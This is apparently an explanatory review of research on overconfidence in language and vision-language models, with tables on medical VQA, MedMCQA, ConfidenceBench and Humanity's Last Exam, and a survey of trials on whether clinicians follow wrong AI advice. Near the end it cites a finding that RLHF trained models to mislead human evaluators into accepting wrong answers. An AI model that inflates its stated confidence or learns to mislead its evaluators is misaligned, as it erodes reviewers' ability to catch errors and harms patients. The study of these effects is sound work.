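If specialization were the main cause of overconfidence in medicine, general-purpose models should show little of it. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, from April 2026, covers eight general-purpose open models that answer questions about X-rays and other medical images. The table gives results for sampled confidence, which is based on 20 answers per question.

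| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Larger size did not help. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. The largest Qwen model was 9 points more accurate than the smallest, but also 9 points more confident.

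So a model can be badly overconfident about medical images without any specialization. We can't tell whether specialization adds to the problem, because the study includes no specialized models. It also includes no non-medical images, so we don't know how much of the overconfidence is specific to medicine.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3 8B got about the same share of the same questions right, yet Qwen was overconfident by 34 points and InternVL by 19. LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered the fewest correctly but had one of the smallest gaps between confidence and accuracy. Something about how developers built these models must account for the differences.

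Platt scaling, a simple correction, removed most of the overconfidence. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The remaining error was larger when the researchers used bins with equal numbers of answers, at 0.109 on closed questions and 0.100 on open ones.

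AUROC, which Platt scaling can't change, stayed between 0.52 and 0.60 on closed questions and between 0.60 and 0.71 on open ones. To improve it, the researchers had to add new information, a score based on how the model's answers changed when they slightly altered the image. This raised AUROC by an average of about 5 points across all eight models.

Platt scaling also works only for questions about as difficult as the ones it was fitted on. If it were fitted on the licensing exam, it would lower the general model's confidence in the earlier example from 90% to 70%, which is right for that exam but still 30 points too high for specialist medicine.

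In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (August 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 500 written questions from MedMCQA. They asked each model to state its confidence and recorded token probabilities for every model except GPT-5, whose developer does not make them available. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that option as correct. The table shows results for the original and altered questions, using stated confidence.

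| Model | Intact: accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Option removed: accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 38.2% | 86.3% | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 36.8% | 87.1% | 0.491 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 15.6% | 97.0% | 0.814 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 0.760 |

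On the intact questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, though a gap of 2 points is within the margin of error for 500 questions. The older and open models were all overconfident. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B stated almost the same confidence, 90% to 91%, although their accuracy ranged from 71% to 78%, so the least accurate of the three was also the most overconfident. (Some of the reported ECEs are slightly smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is impossible, so differences of a point or so mean little.)

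Removing the correct option lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 64 points but its confidence by only 12, so its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.600. Question difficulty can therefore worsen a model's measured calibration without any change in its training.

Part of the jump comes from the scoring. The questions still included all the patient's details and lacked only the right option, so "insufficient information" is an odd answer to count as correct. It may have been reasonable for a model to choose the closest remaining option, though not to be sure of it. GPT-5 was less sure than the others, giving a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of these questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral.

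Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the intact questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely fell, which they count as a failure to recognize uncertainty. But because the warnings removed no clinical facts, accuracy barely changed either, so a calibrated model would have had no reason to become much less confident.

### Have the latest models improved?

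Newer models may be better calibrated, given GPT-5's good result on intact questions. Developers are best placed to check, but they no longer seem to publish before-and-after comparisons like the one for GPT-4. The review behind that observation, by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, was meant only as an illustration and does not cover the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside researchers can test only the finished versions of commercial models, so they can measure improvement between releases but can't tell which stage of training caused it.

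The most useful comparison of recent releases is *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026). They asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had the models state the probability that each answer was right. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, particular words from famous books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows the models that were tested alongside an older or newer model from the same family.

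| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
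| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The newer Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better Brier scores than their predecessors, and higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. Opus 4.6 had half the ECE of Opus 4.5 but was barely more accurate, and Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5 on both calibration measures while getting slightly fewer questions right. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the newer generation, was the worst of all 15 models.

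None of these questions requires professional expertise, and a quarter of them reward a model for recognizing that it can only guess. A model could learn to assign 25% confidence to an answer about a kiosk in Madrid and still be far too confident in a wrong diagnosis.

For expert questions, the main source is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote for Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. It also uses stated confidence, but reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error in percentage points:

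$$\text{RMS error} = 100\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. It is also never smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, so adding the RMS error to the accuracy gives an upper limit on average confidence. The table shows this limit for eight models, using results for *Humanity's Last Exam* as of May 2026.

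| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84% |

Accuracy varies tenfold, but the upper limit on confidence stays between 82% and 97%, with no clear trend. We would expect roughly this if the better models were as confident as the weaker ones but right more often. The improvement at the top of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard fits the same pattern. In August 2025, the most accurate model got 25% right and had a calibration error of 50. By September 2026, the most accurate model got 55% right, but its calibration error was still 39.

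Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration error here either. Scale Labs lists one model with 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with nearly the same accuracy, has an error of 51. Two weaker models, with accuracies of 20% and 22%, have errors of 34 and 72. Within each pair, the models answered the same questions with similar accuracy, so the difference in error must come from how they were built or run.

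How the organizers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance when it was multiple choice. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up of those 200, it would be 80% confident and never right. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

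Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong. If so, a calibrated model that answered 60% of those questions correctly would score 42% and appear overconfident by 18 points. The exam's organizers partly replicated the finding and have since released revised versions.

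The same model can have very different calibration errors on the two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on the questions from ffrench-Constant and colleagues and an RMS error of 46% on HLE. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had errors of 0.086 and 51%. The different formulas explain some of this roughly sixfold gap, but probably not all of it.

Other recent tests use measures that are harder to interpret. *Certainty robustness* (2026) gives raw calibration scores, which are positive when a model is more confident on correct answers than on wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795, GPT-5.2 8,543, Claude Sonnet 4.5 7,876 and Llama 4 Scout −1,785. These scores can't be converted to ECE. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts agree better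 with their stated confidence, but models can be consistent in this way and still be overconfident.

The stated confidence of several leading models has become better calibrated on general questions. Calibration error has also fallen on expert questions, but much of that fall may reflect higher accuracy, an effect that will continue as models improve. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 HLE questions, so its average confidence there can't exceed its accuracy by more than 20 points, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

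### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Keng and Sun's medical Llama and LLaVA-Med both differ from their general counterparts in much more than medical content, so researchers would need to train the models themselves to isolate the effect of specialization.

Tang and Chen (2026) show in *OmniMed-Jev* that such control is feasible. They trained two versions of one medical model on the same images, with the same adapter settings and main training budget. One version wrote its answer as text, and the other assigned a probability to each answer on a list. The second version's calibration error was up to ten times lower, with similar accuracy on most tasks. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the second version had an extra trained component and learned from more labels per image, and the researchers compared the two at the training step where that version had done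 best in validation.

Their experiment varied the form of the answer. To test specialization, researchers would vary the subject:

1. Start with one base model and fine-tune one copy on medical questions and another on general ones. Use the same number of examples, answer format, learning rate and number of passes. The share of questions that the base model can already answer should also match, since Wang and colleagues found that these inflate confidence.
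2. Give a second pair of copies the same fine-tuning followed by identical preference training, to show whether any harm comes from the subject, the preferences or the combination.
3. Test every copy, and the base model, on medical and general questions of matched difficulty. Other models should set the difficulty ratings, because choosing questions that the tested model fails would build in overconfidence.
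4. Report accuracy, ECE and AUROC for both token probability and stated confidence.

Let $G(m,q)$ be the average confidence of model $m$ on questions $q$ minus its accuracy. The effect of medical training that is specific to medicine is then

$$D = \bigl[G(\text{med},\text{med}) - G(\text{gen},\text{med})\bigr] - \bigl[G(\text{med},\text{gen}) - G(\text{gen},\text{gen})\bigr],$$

where the first label in each bracket is the training and the second is the questions. Suppose the general copy is overconfident by 15 points on both kinds of question, and the medical copy by 25 on medical questions and 17 on general ones. Then $D = 10 - 2 = 8$. Medical training has made the model 8 points more overconfident in its own field, beyond a 2-point effect that appears everywhere.

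If confidence stays near 90% and medical training raises accuracy on medical questions, $D$ will be negative. A clearly positive $D$ would support the claim that specialization raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy. Matching difficulty matters because it gives both sets of questions the same room for overconfidence.

Comparing models by AUROC also requires questions of similar difficulty. A model might report 90% confidence on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and be right exactly that often, but be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either group. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on each group but 0.77 on an equal mix of the two. A general model could therefore look better at spotting its own errors just because its test included more easy questions. The near-chance AUROC of 0.506 that She and colleagues found on specialist questions may partly reflect the same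 effect, since on a uniformly hard test, differences in difficulty can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The test sets would have to be fairly large. If the models are right about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in overconfidence between two models requires roughly 1,600 questions. Detecting a $D$ of that size requires about twice as many questions of each kind. Having every model answer the same questions would reduce these numbers. Because training runs differ, the test would also need several copies of each model.

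The medical questions should also include specialties missing from the training data. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked how often they were right. In other domains, it tracked only how consistently they gave the same answer, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. A model fine-tuned on cardiology could therefore pass a calibration test in cardiology and still be overconfident about a rare skin disease.

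## Do overconfident models mislead expert reviewers?

A dermatologist might spot the cardiology model's mistake about a rare skin disease, however sure the model seemed. If experts usually catch such mistakes, overconfidence does little more than waste their time. Specialized models make overconfidence more harmful only if experts follow wrong advice, follow it more often when the model seems confident, and get more misleading confidence from specialized models than from general ones. There is good evidence that experts follow wrong advice and mixed evidence that confidence makes them do so more often. There is almost no evidence on whether specialized models mislead experts more than general ones do.

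### Experts and wrong advice

In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge a model's output critically. Half were offered the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

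Each error probably lowered scores more than these averages suggest. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three stayed the same, the raw gap of 11.6 points means a drop of about 23 points on the cases with errors. Some participants also never read the bad advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

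But the trial had no group working without AI. Good advice may have raised the control group's score, so the gap may reflect both the harm of bad advice and the lost benefit of good advice. The trial shows that physicians' results depended heavily on the model's advice, but not that the misled group did worse than it would have done without AI.

Studies of medical images suggest that experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The table shows how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly,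 and how often the aneurysm readers rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms, AI right | Mammograms, AI wrong | Brain scans, without AI | Brain scans, with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate. With wrong ones, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than with correct suggestions. In the aneurysm study, the most experienced readers seem not to have been misled at all. That study makes the better comparison because the same people also read the scans without AI, but each of its figures comes from only 30 readings.

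Wrong advice also misleads physicians when they think it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say* (2021), human experts wrote all the advice on chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy regardless of the label.

Models may both help and harm specialists less than non-specialists. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each three times: without advice, after seeing a model's ten suggestions, and after reading its reasoning. The model significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists in blood diseases. When the model's list didn't include the right diagnosis, physicians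 often failed to improve, and some did worse than they had on their own.

Experts also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

So experts need to know when to defer, and asking them to think harder about it may not be enough. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports on 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom had to consider how far to trust an AI system's suggestions in each of 20 cases. These ten judged how far to trust the suggestions correctly 61.5% of the time. They reached the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged correctly and 20.8% of those where they hadn't. They were right in 41.5% of all cases, compared with 46% for physicians without the extra step, a difference that could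 easily be due to chance.

An accurate confidence score could give experts the information they lack, and an inflated one could mislead them further. None of these experiments tested either effect, because they varied whether the advice was right or how physicians used it, not how confident it seemed.

### Does confidence make experts likelier to follow?

A direct test would show two groups of experts the same advice, with the same errors, and change only how confident the model seems. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) comes close. It varied the confidence score shown with an AI system's advice on breast cancer. A low score made participants less likely to agree with the advice and slower to reach a diagnosis, but did not significantly change how well they did. A high score had no significant effect on agreement, though the estimate was in the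 expected direction and more than half the size of the low score's effect.

If this asymmetry is real, overconfidence does harm mostly by removing warnings. A model that reports 95% confidence when it should report 60% may not persuade an expert, but it gives her no reason to check the answer more carefully. This also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people relied on plain answers about as often as emphatic ones.

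In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain. The effect was reliable but small, a rise from about 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. This finding is about participants' confidence, not whether they followed the system's advice.

Physicians do seem to use a good reliability signal when they are given one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was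 the average of judgments by three language models from different families.

The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case rating. It also doesn't test a model's confidence in its own answers, since other models supplied the rating. But if physicians respond to a rating that indicates likely errors, a falsely reassuring rating could plausibly do harm.

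Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built two simulated assistants, one calibrated and one overconfident. Each participant answered 30 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Lay people used both assistants for science questions. Doctors used only the calibrated one, for diagnoses, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough doctors to test the overconfident one too.

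Both assistants drew their displayed confidence from the same range, 50% to 95%. The overconfident one was simply right less often at each level. If $c$ is the confidence it displayed, its average chance of being right was

$$\frac{0.5 + 2c}{3},$$

so an answer at 90% was right about 77% of the time. Comparing the two assistants therefore shows what happens when advice is worse than it looks. It can't show whether a higher number would have persuaded more people, because the numbers were equally high in both cases. The overconfidence was also mild, about 7 points on average, compared with 19 to 34 points for general-purpose models on medical images.

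The overconfident assistant produced the most low-trust interactions, probably because participants saw every mistake straight away. Doctors using the calibrated assistant rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise, counting only cases where they had first given a different answer. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. An overconfident model could therefore mislead doctors until they noticed its errors and then lead them to ignore good advice.

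Those percentages don't prove that trust caused the errors, because the researchers didn't assign trust at random. Doctors who gave high ratings may have differed from the others in skill or care. The researchers then got better evidence by randomly assigning some participants to see hedged explanations of why the assistant might be wrong whenever their trust was above 8. At those times, these participants followed wrong advice 10% to 23% less, and their final answers were more accurate. The reduction appeared for doctors and for both assistants.

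This suggests that expressing doubt reduces reliance on wrong answers. But the explanations also named alternatives, which could help a doctor see the mistake regardless of tone. Among lay participants, a ten-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance too, so part of the benefit may come from having to stop and think.

### Explanations and visible doubt

In a randomized trial with 101 American radiologists, a list of possible diagnoses seemed to be treated with less care than a single answer, even though a list looks less certain. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each radiologist 20 cases with images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

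The table shows how often the model's top diagnosis was right in each format, and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when it was wrong.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Wrong diagnosis matched, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis matched, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | no such cases | 30.4% |

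Radiologists' answers matched the model's wrong diagnosis at least twice as often when it was at the top of a list as when it was shown alone. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning had the best results overall, 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong on five cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it reasoned step by step. If the seven included more cases that radiologists also tend to get wrong, radiologists would have agreed with the model's errors more often, even without following it. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage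 of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Their trial shows that the form of an explanation can matter, but it is poor evidence about the effect of confidence, because they did not vary it separately.

Experts may also ignore a confidence score when they have better information. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. This happened 1,440 times.

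An experienced player watched recordings and noted what the teams cited when they revised an answer. The teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and confidence scores in only 2.2%. Ignoring such scores is reasonable, since the teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on them. On one question about the periodic table, for example, one system answered "carbon" at 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" at 87%.

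The players may still have used the numbers without mentioning them. Gor and colleagues also found that confidence didn't strongly predict whether a team would switch its answer, which supports the evidence from the recordings. But they didn't vary confidence at random, so a system could have been more confident on easy questions, for example, where the players already knew the answer.

When a team's first answer was right, it switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. Teams ended with 81.7% of answers correct, up from 42.8% before they saw the AI systems' answers. The 1.7% is much lower than the 26% for trusting doctors, but the doctors' figure covers only cases where the assistant disagreed with them and was wrong, whereas the teams' figure seems to include questions on which the AI systems agreed with them. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one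 more than 10% of the time.

These players used agreement between systems as their measure of confidence, and it could mislead them too. When one of the two AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this. An expert whose first impression is wrong may therefore be most at risk from a model that confirms it.

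Tone could matter more than numbers, since most chat answers contain no percentage. Sánchez notes that the studies in his review did not directly test how assured wording affects clinicians. A randomized study listed by the University of California, San Francisco, will instead test whether numerical uncertainty helps, by comparing whether clinicians make better diagnoses of patients with chest pain or breathlessness when AI predictions come with 95% confidence intervals.

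### Learning to discount an overconfident model

The cleanest test of overconfidence used lay people. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the claim was right and immediately found out. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so only the AI system's confidence could help them judge.

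The simulated system was right half the time in every condition. In the standard condition, its confidence averaged about 50%. In the overconfident condition, Li and Steyvers raised all its scores, bringing the average to about 69%. They lowered the scores in a third condition and reversed them in a fourth, where high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong. The table compares the first ten trials with the last ten for three of the conditions.

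| Condition | Accuracy, first ten | Accuracy, last ten | Wrong answers accepted, first ten | Wrong answers accepted, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 48% | 18% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 62% | 19% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 68% | 35% |

At first, participants accepted 62% of the overconfident system's wrong answers, compared with 48% in the standard condition. The systems were equally accurate, so apart from chance, the higher confidence scores must explain most of the difference. This is good evidence that overconfidence misleads people who are new to a system. By the end of 50 trials, the difference had almost disappeared.

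Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the system's confidence $c$ into the participant's belief $v$ that the answer is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This has the same form as Platt scaling, with $b$ as the offset and $w$ as the slope. After each answer, the participant adjusts both in proportion to the gap between belief and outcome. In the overconfident condition, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while $w$ rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. As a result, a participant's belief that an answer was right fell from about 70% to about 30% for answers at 60% confidence, and rose from about 86% to almost 99% for answers at 90% confidence.

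People can evidently learn to adjust for a model's miscalibrated confidence, but this experiment made it unusually easy because the system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, calculated from the distributions Li and Steyvers used, is above 0.99. On the specialist medical questions tested by She and colleagues, the chat model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. However long doctors practised with that model, they could learn only that its confidence was useless for choosing which answers to check.

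The reversed condition was harder for participants. After 30 trials, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Reinforcement learning can also reverse a real model's confidence signal, and many users would probably struggle to use the reversed signal.

The trivia players show that experts can learn under more realistic conditions. When a team's two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, the team picked the right one 27.1% of the time in early play and 75.0% of the time later. In one case, a system guessed "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was "Christ", and its team immediately stopped it from answering on its own. But in 73% of such decisions, teams acted later than would have been best for their score.

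Participants in both studies soon found out whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed feedback or none. Experts who review a model's work often get feedback late or not at all. A misdiagnosed patient may recover or see another doctor. In mammography, some errors come to light only when a cancer appears between screening rounds. This happened to fewer than two in every thousand women in a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, so a radiologist would rarely get such feedback and might wait months for it.

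Reviewers who use confidence to decide what to check also miss the most useful feedback, which is the model's confident errors. In the overconfident condition, participants adjusted their general trust in the system more after wrong answers than after right ones. Suppose the lawyer's model gives her 100 citations, 85 with high confidence and 15 with low confidence. Ten are wrong, including six in the high-confidence group. She checks the 15 uncertain ones, finds four errors and concludes that the model's confidence is a good guide. She never sees the six confident errors, and checking another hundred citations the same way won't reveal any others.

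She could learn more by checking a random ten of the 85 confident citations in each batch. This would give her a 98% chance of finding at least one error within five batches, but it would add ten checks per batch to the 15 she already had time for. She may also have to start again when the developer releases a new model, since newer models are not always better calibrated.

### Do specialized models mislead experts more?

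The case against specialized models has two gaps. Comparisons such as the one between UltraMedical and Meta's Llama don't establish that specialist training makes a model's confidence more misleading. Even if it does, someone would still have to show that experts accept more errors as a result.

The closest trial compares OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool, with GPT-4. It enrolled 41 internal medicine physicians and finished in December 2025, according to Tundra Space's copy of its registry entry, *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*. The entry, last updated in August 2026, lists no results. The trial measures diagnostic reasoning and management decisions, so it could show which tool helps physicians more. But OpenEvidence retrieves medical literature before it answers, so any difference could come from retrieval rather than specialist training.

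Other comparisons measure the quality of the answers, not how experts use them. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests included 100 real questions from physicians, and 12 clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng et al., 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three newer general models.

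Physicians who grade two answers side by side are looking for faults, whereas a physician who sees a single answer in a busy clinic must first decide whether to check it. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes, although more than 80% of physicians use AI in their work.

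Using a more accurate model doesn't guarantee that fewer errors get past a reviewer. Suppose a general model gets 12 of 100 answers wrong, three of them with high confidence, and a specialist model gets nine wrong, six of them with high confidence. The table shows how many of each model's errors two kinds of reviewer would miss.

| | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 9 |
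| Wrong answers with high confidence | 3 | 6 |
| Errors accepted by a reviewer who misses half the confident errors and a tenth of the others | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Errors accepted by a reviewer who ignores confidence and misses a fifth of all errors | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The specialist model is more accurate, so it is the safer choice for reviewers who ignore its confidence, as the trivia players mostly did, but it is riskier for those who rely on it. Whether specialized models mislead experts therefore depends partly on how the experts use the models' confidence.

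Preference training could matter more than the subject of the training data, because reward models tend to favour unhedged wording. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that RLHF made human evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers.

A trial could test the effect of specialization with two copies of one model, one fine-tuned on medical questions and the other on general ones. Each physician would review one copy's answers to questions that both copies got wrong. Only half the physicians would see the model's confidence. If physicians accepted more errors from the medical copy than from the general one only when they could see its confidence, the confidence would be the cause. If they accepted more either way, the cause would more likely be the answers themselves, which might contain more convincing medical language.

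Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Researchers would need roughly 350 decisions about wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors accepted. With three wrong answers per physician, as in the Pakistani trials, that is about 120 physicians per group, and more if some physicians are consistently more trusting than others.
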